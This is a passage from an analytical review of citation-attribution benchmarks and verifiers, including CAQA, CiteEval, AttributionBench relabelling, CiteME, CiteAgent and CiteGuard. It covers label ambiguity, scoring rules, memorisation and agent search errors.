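| Llama 3.1 (70B), with examples | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
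| Vicuna (13B), fine-tuned on CAQA | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| The same fine-tuned Vicuna, on another benchmark | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Without fine-tuning, the verifiers often labelled partial support as full support. In one example, the answer states that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, but the cited passage only lists Ledger among the stars and doesn't name his role. Hu, Chen and colleagues blame shared keywords: the film and the actor appear in both texts, so a verifier can miss that the passage doesn't link the actor to the character. Current models would probably do better than GPT-4, but this is also the most important error for a binary label, because it turns "not attributable" into "attributable".

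The fine-tuned model's F1 for partial support falls from 0.92 to 0.24 in the last row, where the test set is 215 hand-labelled examples from ALCE, an older benchmark for answers with citations. The model probably learned to recognise how CAQA's generator removes facts, which is easier than recognising partial support in general.

Generated labels can also be wrong. The paper's example of a contradiction pairs the answer "George Pal directed a production called Puppetoons" with a passage about *The Puppetoon Movie*, which Arnold Leibovit directed in 1987. That film is a compilation of Pal's much older shorts. Pal and Leibovit directed different things, so the passage doesn't contradict the answer.

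Yue and colleagues found that contradictions were the hardest category. On 242 examples from Bing's chatbot, GPT-4 had an F1 of 87 out of 100 for attributable claims and 90 for extrapolatory ones, but only 45 for contradictory ones, which models most often accepted as attributable. GPT-4's overall accuracy was 85%, so contradictions can't have been common in the set. A few false alarms are enough to lower the F1 of a rare category, which may partly explain why GPT-4 did much better on contradictions in CAQA, where they make up 27% of the test examples.

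### What the claim and the passage leave open

A passage can support a claim for one reader and not for another. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a news story about the golfer Jack Nicklaus. According to the story, he wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected a sixth in 1986. A summary of the story states that Nicklaus won the Masters Tournament six times. Golf fans know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, so for them the story supports the summary. Other readers would have to look this up.

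Ding, Luo and colleagues gave such sentences a label of their own, "out-dependent". If D is the document, E is knowledge about the world and s is the sentence, then s is out-dependent when D alone does not entail it but D and E together do:

D ⊭ s and (E ∪ D) ⊨ s

Annotators could label a sentence "out-dependent" only after finding a reliable web page with the knowledge missing from the document. Of 2,044 sentences from summaries by several language models, 74% followed from the document alone, about 15% contradicted it or had no basis, and 9% were out-dependent. A binary benchmark has to count that 9% as either supported or unsupported, which makes the share of supported sentences either 83% or 74%. The language models used as verifiers mostly treated out-dependent sentences as supported, even though their instructions defined the label.

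Read literally, the definition covers not only cases like the green jacket but also true statements unrelated to the document, because E alone entails them. If the summary of the golf story also named the capital of France, that sentence would be out-dependent too. For citations, the two cases should be separate, because a reader who looks up green jackets can use the golf story to confirm the six wins but can't use it to confirm the capital of France.

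### Judging a citation against the alternatives

Even a reader with all the necessary knowledge can't tell from one passage whether it was the best one to cite. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, therefore propose judging citations against everything that the system had retrieved. For their benchmark, CiteBench, annotators saw the question, up to ten retrieved passages and the whole answer. They then took each sentence through up to three steps:

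1. **Decide whether the sentence needs a citation.** A sentence that repeats the question, follows from earlier sentences or rests only on the model's own knowledge drops out. "Therefore, an Oreo without the filling has 21.6 calories" is a calculation from figures already given, so it needs no source. Annotators kept 87% of sentences.
2. **Edit the citations.** Annotators could delete a citation if it was misleading, redundant or worse than another retrieved source. They could also add one to supply missing evidence, replace a weaker source or make the sentence more credible.
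3. **Rate the original citations from 1 to 5.** The edits serve as reasons for the rating. A missing piece of evidence should cost more than a redundant citation. Annotators gave 62% of sentences a 5 and 10% a 1.

In one example, an answer about Newton's first law cites a science-fiction film script for the concept of inertia. The script supports the sentence, so a yes-or-no test would accept the citation. CiteEval gives the citation a lower score if the system had also retrieved a physics book.

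Another example is a sentence contrasting two network devices: a hub repeats everything it receives, while a switch can direct traffic. The cited passage covers only the hub, and none of the retrieved passages covers the switch. A binary label gives this citation no credit, although it is the best one available. Xu and colleagues would give it some credit but never the top rating, because readers can't verify the whole sentence and might assume the citation supports the second half too.

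If a model invents a fact that appears in none of the retrieved passages, the opening step classes the sentence as the model's own knowledge and leaves it out of the score. CiteEval therefore measures how well an answer cites the retrieved passages, and an answer with an invented sentence can still get full marks. Only 3% of the sentences in CiteBench were classed as the model's own knowledge, but readers would probably worry about those the most.

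Xu and colleagues also automated the procedure with GPT-4o and compared its ratings with the human ones. The table shows the Pearson correlation for individual sentences, where 1 means a perfect linear match and 0 means no linear relationship. AutoAIS uses an entailment model to test whether a sentence's citations support it, and LQAC uses GPT-4o to test for support.

| Automatic metric | All sentences that need a citation | Only sentences that have one |
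|---|---:|---:|
| CiteEval-Auto (GPT-4o) | 0.731 | 0.469 |
| LQAC recall (GPT-4o) | 0.607 | 0.329 |
| AttrScore, strict version (GPT-4-turbo) | 0.459 | 0.459 |
| AutoAIS recall (T5-XXL) | 0.409 | 0.227 |

The gap between CiteEval-Auto's 0.731 and AutoAIS's 0.409 overstates the benefit of CiteEval-Auto's method, since AutoAIS runs on a much older model. LQAC uses the same model as CiteEval-Auto, so its 0.607 is the fairer comparison. CiteEval-Auto also has an advantage because its prompt contains essentially the same rating guidelines that the human annotators followed.

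In the right-hand column, CiteEval-Auto's lead over AttrScore almost disappears, so much of its advantage comes from sentences that should have a citation and don't. But CiteEval-Auto still has a clear lead on cited sentences in Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the ratings, with 0.44 against 0.28 for the same version of AttrScore.

Counting uncited sentences can also change which system ranks first. Llama-3-70b leads GPT-4o by 0.909 to 0.898 when they count, but GPT-4o leads by 0.949 to 0.926 when they don't.

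### When annotators disagree

With detailed guidelines, people can agree fairly well even on fine-grained labels. After three pilot rounds to remove ambiguities from the instructions, CiteBench's annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha (same scale as Cohen's kappa) of 0.98 for the source of each sentence and 0.77 for the rating. On 398 examples from CAQA, three annotators, all authors of the paper, had a kappa of 0.78. They often confused partial support with irrelevance, because telling them apart requires breaking the answer into separate facts, sometimes in a field the annotator doesn't know.

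The TREC judges had a harder time with real answers. Their labels matched GPT-4o's in 56% of cases when they worked from scratch and in 72% when they saw GPT-4o's label first, although the two conditions used different questions. Seeing the label may have helped the judges notice something, or it may just have swayed them. To study the disagreements, Thakur and colleagues had an independent judge reassess 537 citations. This judge's agreement was poor both with GPT-4o (a kappa of 0.27) and with the original human judges (0.07, barely better than chance).

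In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for bad labels in 14 benchmarks, including ExpertQA and LFQA, which also supply examples to AttributionBench. The researchers first had a language model discard statements that nobody could check in isolation, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept." In a trial on 100 statements from ExpertQA, this deliberately cautious filter discarded 63. After further sampling to balance the labels, the collection had 1,749 examples.

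Reading them all closely would have taken too long, so Seo and colleagues narrowed the search:

- Four language models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, labelled every example and explained their reasoning. For 40% of examples, at least one of them disagreed with the human label.
- Another model checked whether these explanations were complete, coherent and sound. That left 344 examples.
- Two people read each of the 344. They decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

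If both readers found nothing debatable, the example counted as a wrong label when both judged the model's reasoning correct, and as a model error when both judged it incorrect. All other examples counted as ambiguous. The readers at first agreed on only 52.4% of examples, so the team rechecked many of the disagreements to fix simple mistakes. This left 159 ambiguous examples, 117 wrong labels and 68 model errors. When a model rejected the human label and gave an explanation that passed the checks, it was clearly wrong only 20% of the time.

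Of the 1,749 examples, 16% have ambiguous or wrong labels. Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the original benchmarks. Their filter had already removed the vaguest statements, and human readers never saw an example if all four models agreed with its wrong label. However, the readers saw the model's argument before deciding, which may have persuaded them in some close cases.

ExpertQA's labels again look unreliable. Of its 100 examples in the collection, 14 were ambiguous, and corrections raised the number labelled attributable from 50 to 57. At least seven labels must therefore have changed, so at least 21 of the 100 were doubtful. This supports the suspicion that poor labels lower every verifier's score on that dataset.

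The largest group of ambiguous cases, 38%, involved incomplete context, such as a passage that gives only a surname when the claim gives a full name. The disputed Kellie Pickler example from AttributionBench is of this kind. Another 30% involved ambiguous wording. For instance, the betting company Paddy Power described an offensive tweet as a joke and added that "no offense was meant", and readers can disagree about whether that is an apology. Background knowledge accounted for 20% and numerical precision for 10%.

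In one numerical example from AttrScore, an answer gives the average salary of an Amazon software engineer as $131,930, and the source gives $132,147. The gold label is "contradictory", so GPT-4 was marked wrong for accepting the claim. But the numbers differ by only 0.2%, and for most purposes the source supports the answer.

### How the rankings changed

Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous examples and compared nine verifiers before and after. These were the top five before the clean-up:

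| Verifier | Macro-F1 before | Rank before | Macro-F1 after | Rank after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, R1-distilled | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, R1-distilled | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for this task, fell from second place to fifth. The other eight verifiers stayed in the same order.

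This change is weaker evidence than it looks, because an example became a candidate for removal only if a large language model disagreed with its label. Removing such examples helps other large language models, which tend to make similar judgments, more than it helps a specialised model like MiniCheck. Seo and colleagues excluded the four models that had flagged the examples, but the bias remains because the comparison still includes o1 and o3-mini, which are closely related to excluded models.

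The scores on the ambiguous examples show how strong the selection was. Against the original labels, o1 had a macro-F1 of 9.4, far worse than guessing, and MiniCheck had 30.9. Ambiguous examples stayed in the benchmark if the four models happened to agree with the label. The 117 wrong labels are still a good reason to clean the benchmark, but the new ranking may also be biased, this time in favor of large language models.

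Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 gave the same label to 85% of the clean examples but only 69% of the ambiguous ones, which also suggests that the ambiguity is real.

### The case for two labels

The most practical argument for binary labels is that they make different datasets comparable. Seo and colleagues could pool 14 benchmarks only by merging "contradictory" with "not attributable". Even researchers who prefer finer labels merge them to test older verifiers. Hu, Chen and colleagues did this to compare their models with one that has only two outputs, as did Ding, Luo and colleagues after setting aside the uncertain cases. Because finer labels are easy to merge, a benchmark can store them and still report a binary score. Recovering them from binary labels would require reading the examples again.

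A single percentage is also easy to read if the reader knows how partial support is counted. The TREC percentages below show how much this matters. They come from the 6,742 citations that people judged from scratch and GPT-4o judged separately.

| How partial support counts | Score from human judges | Score from GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|
| As no support | 41% | 46% |
| As half support, the TREC rule | 53% | 64% |
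| As full support | 65% | 82% |

The same human labels give anything from 41% to 65%, depending on how partial support is counted. An advantage of the strict rule, which AttributionBench also uses, is that it brings the human and GPT-4o totals closest together. GPT-4o chose "partial support" much more often than people did and "no support" about half as often, so the totals diverge when partial support earns credit. Even when the totals are similar, the judges may have disagreed about individual citations.

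Disagreement over single citations matters less when comparing whole systems. Thakur and colleagues ranked 45 submissions by average support, once with human labels and once with GPT-4o's. The rankings had a Kendall correlation above 0.79, so about nine in ten pairs of systems came out in the same order, even though the labels often differed on individual citations.

Someone checking a particular answer needs more than the average. Ding, Luo and colleagues split supported sentences into those that closely restate the document and those that a reader has to infer from it. They then accepted only the sentences that GPT-5 placed in the first group. These made up more than 60% of all sentences, and fewer than 4% of them were unsupported. GPT-5 had access to web pages that the annotators had collected, so results elsewhere might be worse. But a person with limited time could check the remaining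 sentences first.

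## Finding the paper an author cited: CiteME

AttributionBench and the finer-grained schemes all give the verifier a piece of evidence to judge, whereas CiteME tests whether a model can identify the source without being given it. Press and colleagues took passages from machine learning papers, replaced one citation in each with "[CITATION]", and asked language models for the title of the missing paper.

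CiteME gives models no list of candidate papers. CiteAgent, which Press and colleagues built for the task, searches for the cited paper on Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine that covered 218 million papers at the time. The older datasets they compared with CiteME offered between 5,000 and 1.7 million candidates, without their full text.

Passages that could cite only one paper are harder to find than one might expect. Press and colleagues illustrate the task on the project's website with a sentence about testing a model on "a dataset consisting of black and white handwritten digits". The expected answer is *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, a 1989 paper. But the best-known dataset of this kind is MNIST, and researchers who use it usually cite a 1998 paper. A model that named the 1998 paper would get no credit, even though its answer was sensible.

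### Choosing the passages by hand

The builders of older citation datasets used programs to cut excerpts out of papers. To see how good these excerpts were, Press and colleagues labelled 50 from each of four datasets. Only 21% of the 200 were "reasonable", meaning that a reader could work out from the excerpt which paper was missing. Their examples of the four labels are short:

| Label | Example | Why it got the label | Share of excerpts |
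|---|---|---|---:|
| Ambiguous | "[CITATION1, CITATION2] explored paper recommendation using deep networks." | Many papers fit | 36.5% |
| Unattributable | "For all of our experiments, we use the hyperparameters from [CITATION]." | The sentence doesn't describe the paper's content | 28.5% |
| Trivial | "SciBERT [CITATION] is a BERT-model pretrained on scientific texts." | The sentence names the model in the paper's title | 14% |
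| Reasonable | A sentence about using a database of 10,297 ICLR papers from 2018 to 2022, "assembled by [CITATION]" | The years and the exact size point to one paper | 21% |

(Hyperparameters are the settings of a training run, and ICLR is a machine learning conference.)

An automatic count supports the complaint about ambiguity. In the dataset drawn from the preprint server arXiv, at least 55% of excerpts cite several papers at the same point, but only one of those papers counts as correct.

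Some of the labels are debatable. One excerpt labelled "reasonable" credits variational autoencoders, a type of generative model, with outlier robustness, stable training and "interpretable, disentangled representations", but many papers make these points. A stricter reader would put the share of reasonable excerpts below 21%.

For CiteME, four graduate students in machine learning looked for passages that cited a single paper and gave enough context to identify that paper with little background knowledge. They kept a passage only if at least two of them judged it reasonable, and they slightly reworded some passages.

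This makes CiteME's citations unusually clear, so a score on it doesn't predict how often a system would find the source behind a typical sentence. *Abstention vs. Hallucination* (2024) instead keeps fragmented and number-heavy excerpts, because real papers contain many of them, and lets the model answer "PASS" when it is uncertain.

### Removing what GPT-4o knew

The students collected 254 excerpts. Press and colleagues gave each one to GPT-4o five times, without internet access or other tools. They removed the 124 excerpts for which GPT-4o could name the right paper, since it could only have done so from memory, which left 130.

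The filter is needed because an excerpt doesn't test a model's ability to find a paper if the model already knows the answer. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had also used a strong model to remove easy items. But filtering against a strong model changes what the scores mean, which is easy to miss in CiteME's headline numbers.

GPT-4o scores 0% without search because the benchmark's filter removed the excerpts it could answer, which were 49% of the total. The conference slides by Press and colleagues nevertheless put "GPT-4o accuracy: 0%" next to "Human accuracy: 69.7%". The zero also depends on the prompt. When the prompt included a worked example, GPT-4o named the right paper for 7.6% of the excerpts it had previously failed.

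In the abstract, Press and colleagues write that language models achieve "only 4.2-18.5% accuracy and humans 69.7%". LLaMA-3-70B scored 4.2% and Claude 3 Opus scored 18.5%, both without search. Both were tested on excerpts selected because a third model had failed on them. Large language models train on much of the same text, so this filter probably also removed many excerpts that these two could have answered.

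How many is unknown, since the paper gives no scores for the removed excerpts. If Claude 3 Opus could have answered a share x of those 124, its score on the whole collection would have been

(124x + 130 × 0.185) ÷ 254

This is 9% if Claude 3 Opus got none of them right, 34% if it got half right and 58% if it got them all right. So 18.5% is a poor estimate of how often a 2024 model could name a cited paper from memory.

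It also isn't comparable with the human score, because the people could search. GPT-4o's best 2024 score with search, 35.3%, is a fairer comparison. People might also have scored above 69.7% on the full collection, since the papers GPT-4o could name without searching were presumably better known.

The filter also distorts comparisons between models. Claude 3 Opus could answer 15% to 18% of the questions from memory, while GPT-4o could answer almost none because the filter had removed the ones it could answer that way. Claude 3 Opus keeps this advantage when both models can search.

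### How well people did

To check that the excerpts were solvable, Press and colleagues recruited 20 experts who had not helped to build the benchmark. Each expert had up to two minutes for each of five excerpts. They found the cited paper 69.7% of the time and took 38.2 seconds on average.

Five more experts then tried excerpts that someone in the first group had attempted. The two experts who tried each excerpt gave the same answer in 71% of cases, and at least one of them was right in 93%.

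The 93% is good evidence that nearly all of these excerpts contain enough information to identify the cited paper. Two people working together couldn't reach that score, though, because when their answers differ, somebody has to know which one is right.

The figures also imply that these experts did better than 69.7%. Both were wrong in 7% of cases, so at most 7 of the 71 points of agreement are shared mistakes, and both were right in 64% to 71% of cases. Their average individual accuracy was therefore between 78.5% and 82%. Either the second group was better at the task or the repeated excerpts were easier. People could do better than either 69.7% or 80% without the two-minute limit.

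### CiteAgent's search loop

CiteAgent is a language model with access to three commands:

- **Search** sends a query to Semantic Scholar and returns ten papers, sorted by relevance or by number of citations, with their titles and abstracts. The system hides the paper that the excerpt comes from, so the model can't look up the answer in its bibliography. It also hides anything published later.
- **Read** returns the full text of one paper, if a free PDF exists.
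- **Select** submits a paper as the answer and ends the run.

Before each command, the model writes a short reason for it. After 14 actions the system tells it to choose.

In one run shown on the website of Press and colleagues, the excerpt says the missing paper showed that a model can solve ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, "to high accuracy using only local information". GPT-4o first searched for "ImageNet solved with local information" and found nothing relevant. It then searched for "ImageNet high accuracy using local texture features", taking the last three words from the excerpt's next sentence. This search found *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, which GPT-4o read and selected.

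Press and colleagues tested CiteAgent with three models, with and without each kind of command. They also varied whether the prompt contained a demonstration, a complete worked example of a search. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Commands | Demonstration | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3-70B | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | No | 0 | 4.2 | 15.1 |
| None | Yes | 7.6 | 5.9 | 18.5 |
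| Search | No | 26.1 | 21.0 | 26.1 |
| Search | Yes | 29.4 | 2.5 | 27.7 |
| Search and read | No | 22.7 | – | 27.7 |
| Search and read | Yes | 35.3 | – | 26.1 |

Search made the largest difference. The benefit of reading whole papers is much less clear, because doing so raised GPT-4o's score by 5.9 points with a demonstration but lowered it by 3.4 points without one.

Some of the low scores result from technical failures. LLaMA-3-70B fell to 2.5% because the demonstration and the search results together exceeded its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The same limit prevented it from reading papers. Claude 3 Opus often broke the required output format when the prompt contained the demonstration, and much less often when it didn't. This could explain why the demonstration didn't help when the model could read papers.

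The differences also come from a small number of answers. The published percentages fit 119 excerpts, not the full 130. For example, 42 correct answers out of 119 make 35.3%, but no whole number out of 130 does. The paper's breakdown of results by year also fits 119, with 73 older excerpts and 46 from 2024. The data file in Press and colleagues' repository marks each excerpt as "train" or "test", so the 119 are probably the test portion.

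CiteAgent's score of 35.3% on 119 excerpts has a margin of error of about plus or minus nine points. That is precise enough to show that CiteAgent was well below human level, but not to show that reading helped. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) repeated the test five times and got an average of 35.4%, so the original score was not peculiar to one run. Their own system reached 68.1%.

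The comparison with earlier methods is weaker than it looks. Press and colleagues report 0% for SPECTER and SPECTER2, which convert a text into a list of numbers so that related papers get similar numbers. Press and colleagues used these numbers to match each excerpt to the paper in Semantic Scholar with the closest title and abstract. But these models represent whole papers, and an excerpt may devote only a few words to the paper it cites. A retrieval model trained on such excerpts might have done better.

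CiteAgent with GPT-4o took 83 seconds per excerpt, about twice as long as the human experts, and cost about $1.20 each time.

### How CiteAgent went wrong

Press and colleagues read 50 of the runs in which the best version of CiteAgent chose the wrong paper.

CiteAgent misunderstood the excerpt in half of them. One excerpt credits Reed and colleagues with generating images from text by training "a conditional GAN [CITATION]". A GAN, or generative adversarial network, is an image generator trained to produce images that a second network classifies as real. Reed's paper is cited earlier in the sentence, so the missing citation is only for "conditional GAN". CiteAgent searched for "Reed text-guided image generation conditional GAN", which leads towards Reed's paper rather than the missing one.

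In another 32% (16 cases), CiteAgent interpreted the excerpt correctly but chose a paper that only roughly matched it. One excerpt describes a study in which humans handled noisy and blurred images better than neural networks did, even after the networks had extra training on such images. CiteAgent chose a paper that compares humans and machines but includes no networks with this training. In two of the 16 cases, the right paper was in the search results, but CiteAgent did not choose it.

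In the remaining 18%, CiteAgent found a paper that described the right one, but submitted the paper containing the description. One excerpt concerns a proof that transformers, the networks behind modern language models, can't reliably recognise certain formal languages. CiteAgent read a paper that discusses this result and noted that the text mentioned "Hahn's work", but it selected that paper instead of searching for Hahn's.

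The prompt included instructions for avoiding this mistake. When the model read a paper that cites the right one, it was supposed to find the right paper's full title in the references and search for it. In the example about noise and blur, CiteAgent also chose a paper that cites the right one, so in both cases it could have found the answer by following one reference.

The Hahn error would matter less in a test of support, where a verifier might accept a second-hand description, as with the review article in the pelorin example. But in the excerpt, the missing citation is the subject of the sentence "[CITATION] investigates transformers' theoretical expressiveness", so citing a paper that only reports Hahn's investigation would credit the wrong people.

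Aside from these errors of understanding, 5.8% of runs had technical problems, such as output that the system couldn't parse or a dead link to a PDF.

### What o1-preview remembered

Press and colleagues first posted the paper in July 2024 and revised it that November. The final version includes several newer models, including o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. With search and read commands, o1-preview scored 61.3%, compared with 69.7% for humans. It still scored 38.7% without any commands.

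The filter was meant to keep models from answering from memory. It removed excerpts whose answers GPT-4o could recall, but o1-preview could recall the answers to 46 of the remaining excerpts. Within four months of publication, CiteME no longer mainly tested search ability in the strongest model evaluated on it.

Press and colleagues write that o1-preview "appears to have memorized 38.7% of the dataset", which makes its improvement over GPT-4o hard to interpret. Subtracting the memory score from the search score gives 22.6 points for o1-preview and 27.7 for GPT-4o, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the benchmark can't measure whether a model could have found a paper it had already memorized.

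A better comparison uses only the excerpts for which a model couldn't name the cited paper from memory. Let m be the model's score without commands and s its score with search and reading. If the model still names every paper it named without commands, it finds a share (s − m) ÷ (1 − m) of the papers it missed without them. The last column below gives this share for the published scores.

| Model | From memory | With search and reading | Share of unknown papers found |
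|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3 Opus | 18.5% | 26.1% | 9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 8.4% | 27.7% | 21% |
| o1-mini | 10.9% | 34.5% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 35.3% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.2% | 40.3% | 34% |
| o1-preview | 38.7% | 61.3% | 37% |

By this estimate, o1-preview was barely better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at finding unfamiliar papers, although their overall scores differ by 21 points. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could search but not read, it scored 43.7% overall and found an estimated 38% of unfamiliar papers, level with o1-preview.

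The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The papers that o1-preview couldn't name without search are probably more obscure than those Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't name, and so harder to find, which would make o1-preview look worse than it was. But partial recall also helps with searching. A model that recalls part of a title can search for it and confirm the match, while one with no recall of the paper has to guess the title's wording from the excerpt. A successful search may therefore reflect recall as well as discovery. Published answers for each excerpt, with and without search, would at least show whether the models still identified with search the papers they had identified without it.

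"Memorised" can also mean three different things. The model might have seen CiteME's answers in its training data, although this is less likely for o1-preview, which came out only two months after the benchmark. It might have seen the paper that the excerpt comes from, with the citation in place and the title in the bibliography. Or it might know the cited paper well enough to recognise a description of it, as a specialist would. All three can produce the same correct title, so the score doesn't distinguish them, although only recognising a paper from its description is useful outside the benchmark.

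Models also tend to remember famous papers better. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) tested models that wrote bibliography entries and could search the web. GPT-5 skipped the search for 49 entries, 48 of them for popular papers, and got 85.1% of the details in those entries right. Because GPT-5 chose when to skip the search, it would probably be less accurate from memory on popular papers in general.

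Press and colleagues looked for signs of memory by comparing excerpts from 2024 with older ones. Training data for the three models they checked ended in August or October 2023. Even with search, all three did somewhat worse on the 2024 excerpts:

| Model | Before 2024 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 33% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42% | 37% |

CiteME concludes that models do better on papers from their training data. This may be true, but gaps of four to seven points between groups of 73 and 46 excerpts could easily arise by chance. It is also unclear whether the dates are those of the cited papers, as in the table's caption, or of the papers that the excerpts come from, as in the text around it. A paper from 2024 can cite one from 2015, which could have been in every model's training data. Splitting the scores without search by the age of the cited paper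 would have tested the conclusion more directly.

Newer excerpts solve the problem only temporarily. *ReCite* (2026) tests its citation system on papers from 2024 and 2025, but acknowledges that the training data of its larger competitors "almost certainly" includes those papers. CiteME's answers have been public since 2024, so a current model's score on it would be even harder to interpret than o1-preview's.

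### Naming a source without checking it

CiteME tests only whether a model can identify the paper an author cited, not whether that paper supports the sentence. GPT-4o identified the right paper for 29.4% of the excerpts after seeing only search results with titles and abstracts, and o1-preview did so for 38.7% without seeing any text from the cited papers, so neither could have checked a claim against the full paper.

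Under the selection rules, the cited paper should provide evidence for the statement in the excerpt. But Press and colleagues describe no step in which anyone compared the paper with the statement, and some suitable excerpts contain little to check. For example, the sentence about the ICLR database mostly identifies the data that the citing authors used.

Press and colleagues hope that progress on CiteME will lead to systems that can verify every claim a language model makes. Such a system would have to find a likely source and then judge whether it supports the claim, as the verifiers in AttributionBench do. It would also have to recognise when no source exists, but every CiteME excerpt has a correct answer, and CiteAgent has to submit a paper even if none of its search results fit. A system trained to do well on this task would learn to return the closest match even for a finding that a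 chatbot had invented, which could make the finding look better supported than it is.

*ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same task, is more explicit about this limit. It treats recovering the cited paper as a first stage, to be followed by a separate check of whether that paper supports the claim.

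## Later tests of citation recovery, and citations that are also right

CiteME gives credit only for the paper that the author cited, even when another paper would also be acceptable. Press and colleagues tried to make this fair by choosing excerpts for which the cited paper was the "only possible reference", but later work found acceptable alternatives for some of these excerpts.

The problem is older than language models. *Citation Recommendation* (2020), a survey, calls the usual test "re-prediction" because the system has to predict a choice the author has already made. Of the 17 methods it covers for suggesting a citation at a particular point in a text, 15 used this test. The test is still common. *What Should I Cite?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with 8,541 test items for predicting citations at marked places in papers, and it also scores predictions against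 the papers' original citations.

The papers an author cites are only a sample of those that would be suitable. *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps* (2017), a thesis, points out that authors don't know all of the relevant literature and that many journals limit the number of references. Authors also cite some papers only to dismiss them. *Citation Recommendation using Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2025) lists several biases, including preferences for familiar authors, papers that share the citing author's viewpoint and papers without a paywall.

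*Finding News Citations for Wikipedia* (2017) therefore treats the exact-match score as a lower bound. For a second score, crowd workers compared each new article the system suggested with the one already cited on Wikipedia, and the new article counted as correct if most workers found it appropriate. CiteGuard applies much the same idea to CiteME.

### CiteGuard's extra searches

CiteGuard, by Choi and colleagues, keeps CiteAgent's basic search loop and adds three actions:

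- **Search text snippets** looks for a phrase in the full text of many papers at once and returns the matching passages.
- **Find in text** looks for a phrase inside one paper, so the model doesn't have to read all of it.
- **Ask for more context** returns the text around the excerpt in the citing paper, with the citation still hidden.

With Kimi-K2 as the language model, CiteAgent found the paper the author had cited for 36.2% of the excerpts. Adding only the request for context raised this to 53.1%, adding only the snippet search raised it to 57.7%, and adding both raised it to 59.7%. Snippet search probably helps because an author may mention a detail that isn't in the cited paper's title or abstract. It also works when the system can't open the PDF.

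The best version of CiteGuard, with DeepSeek-R1, averaged 68.1% over five runs, against 69.2% for people. The standard deviation between runs was 5.8 points, so the difference of about one point means little. The conditions were also unequal, because CiteME's human testers had two minutes and saw only the excerpt, while CiteGuard could look at the surrounding text.

DeepSeek-R1 also came out after CiteME's answers were public, so it may have memorised some of them, as o1-preview did. Choi and colleagues read some of the shortest successful runs and found none in which a model searched directly for the right title. This is weak evidence against memorisation, because a model that can already identify a paper can still begin with a general query and then pick the title from the results.

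Mostly the same excerpts were hard for people and models. People found the paper for 95.5% of the 22 excerpts that all five models had solved in one run, but for 21.7% of the 23 that no model had solved.

### Counting other acceptable papers

CiteGuard's second measure, called agreement, gives credit for any citation that experts accept. For each excerpt in the assessment, at least two annotators with a computer science background looked at the papers that the models had suggested and selected all the suitable ones. A suitable paper had to provide evidence at least as strong as the original citation's. If f(xᵢ) is the set of papers that a model suggests for excerpt xᵢ, and ŷ(xᵢ) is the set that people accepted, then

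agreement = share of excerpts for which f(xᵢ) ∩ ŷ(xᵢ) is not empty.

To get several suggestions, CiteGuard removes the paper it has just chosen from the search results and runs again. The table shows percentages for one suggestion and for five.

| Model in CiteGuard | Author's paper, 1 suggestion | Author's paper, 5 suggestions | Any accepted paper, 1 suggestion | Any accepted paper, 5 suggestions |
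|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.1 | 76.9 | 71.6 | 82.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 59.7 | 70.8 | 71.6 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3 | 53.1 | 69.6 | 66.0 | 85.8 |
| GPT-4o | 45.1 | 56.7 | 62.9 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.2 | 42.4 | 48.4 | 60.8 |

DeepSeek-R1 leads Kimi-K2 by 8.4 points at recovering the citation the author used. When any paper accepted as a suitable citation counts, the two models are level if each makes one suggestion, and DeepSeek-R1 is 5.2 points behind if each makes five. The model that best predicts what an author cited is therefore not clearly the best at finding a suitable citation.

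The reversal is less certain than it looks in the table. Almost none of the agreement percentages correspond to a whole number of excerpts out of 130, but several match a whole number out of 97, so the annotators seem to have assessed only part of the benchmark. With 97 excerpts, Kimi-K2's 5.2-point lead is about five answers. In another of the paper's tables, Kimi-K2 finds the paper the author cited within three suggestions for 75.4% of excerpts, yet the figure for five suggestions is 70.8%. Extra suggestions can't lower this score, so the two figures must come from different runs or procedures, and the gap between them is almost as large as Kimi-K2's lead.

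Agreement also doesn't penalize bad suggestions, so one suitable paper and four irrelevant ones count as a success. The annotators judged only papers that these systems had suggested in a single run, so a new system could find an excellent paper that isn't on the list.

Some of the alternatives are debatable. One excerpt lists image datasets and cites *Cats and Dogs* (2012) for OxfordPets. Choi and colleagues present *The Truth About Cats and Dogs* (2011) as a meaningful alternative, but a reader would follow the citation to find the dataset, so the earlier paper is a poor replacement unless it describes the same images. Choi and colleagues make a similar point when they consider alternatives inappropriate for the sentence "Zephyr-7B-Beta [CITATION] is an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B".

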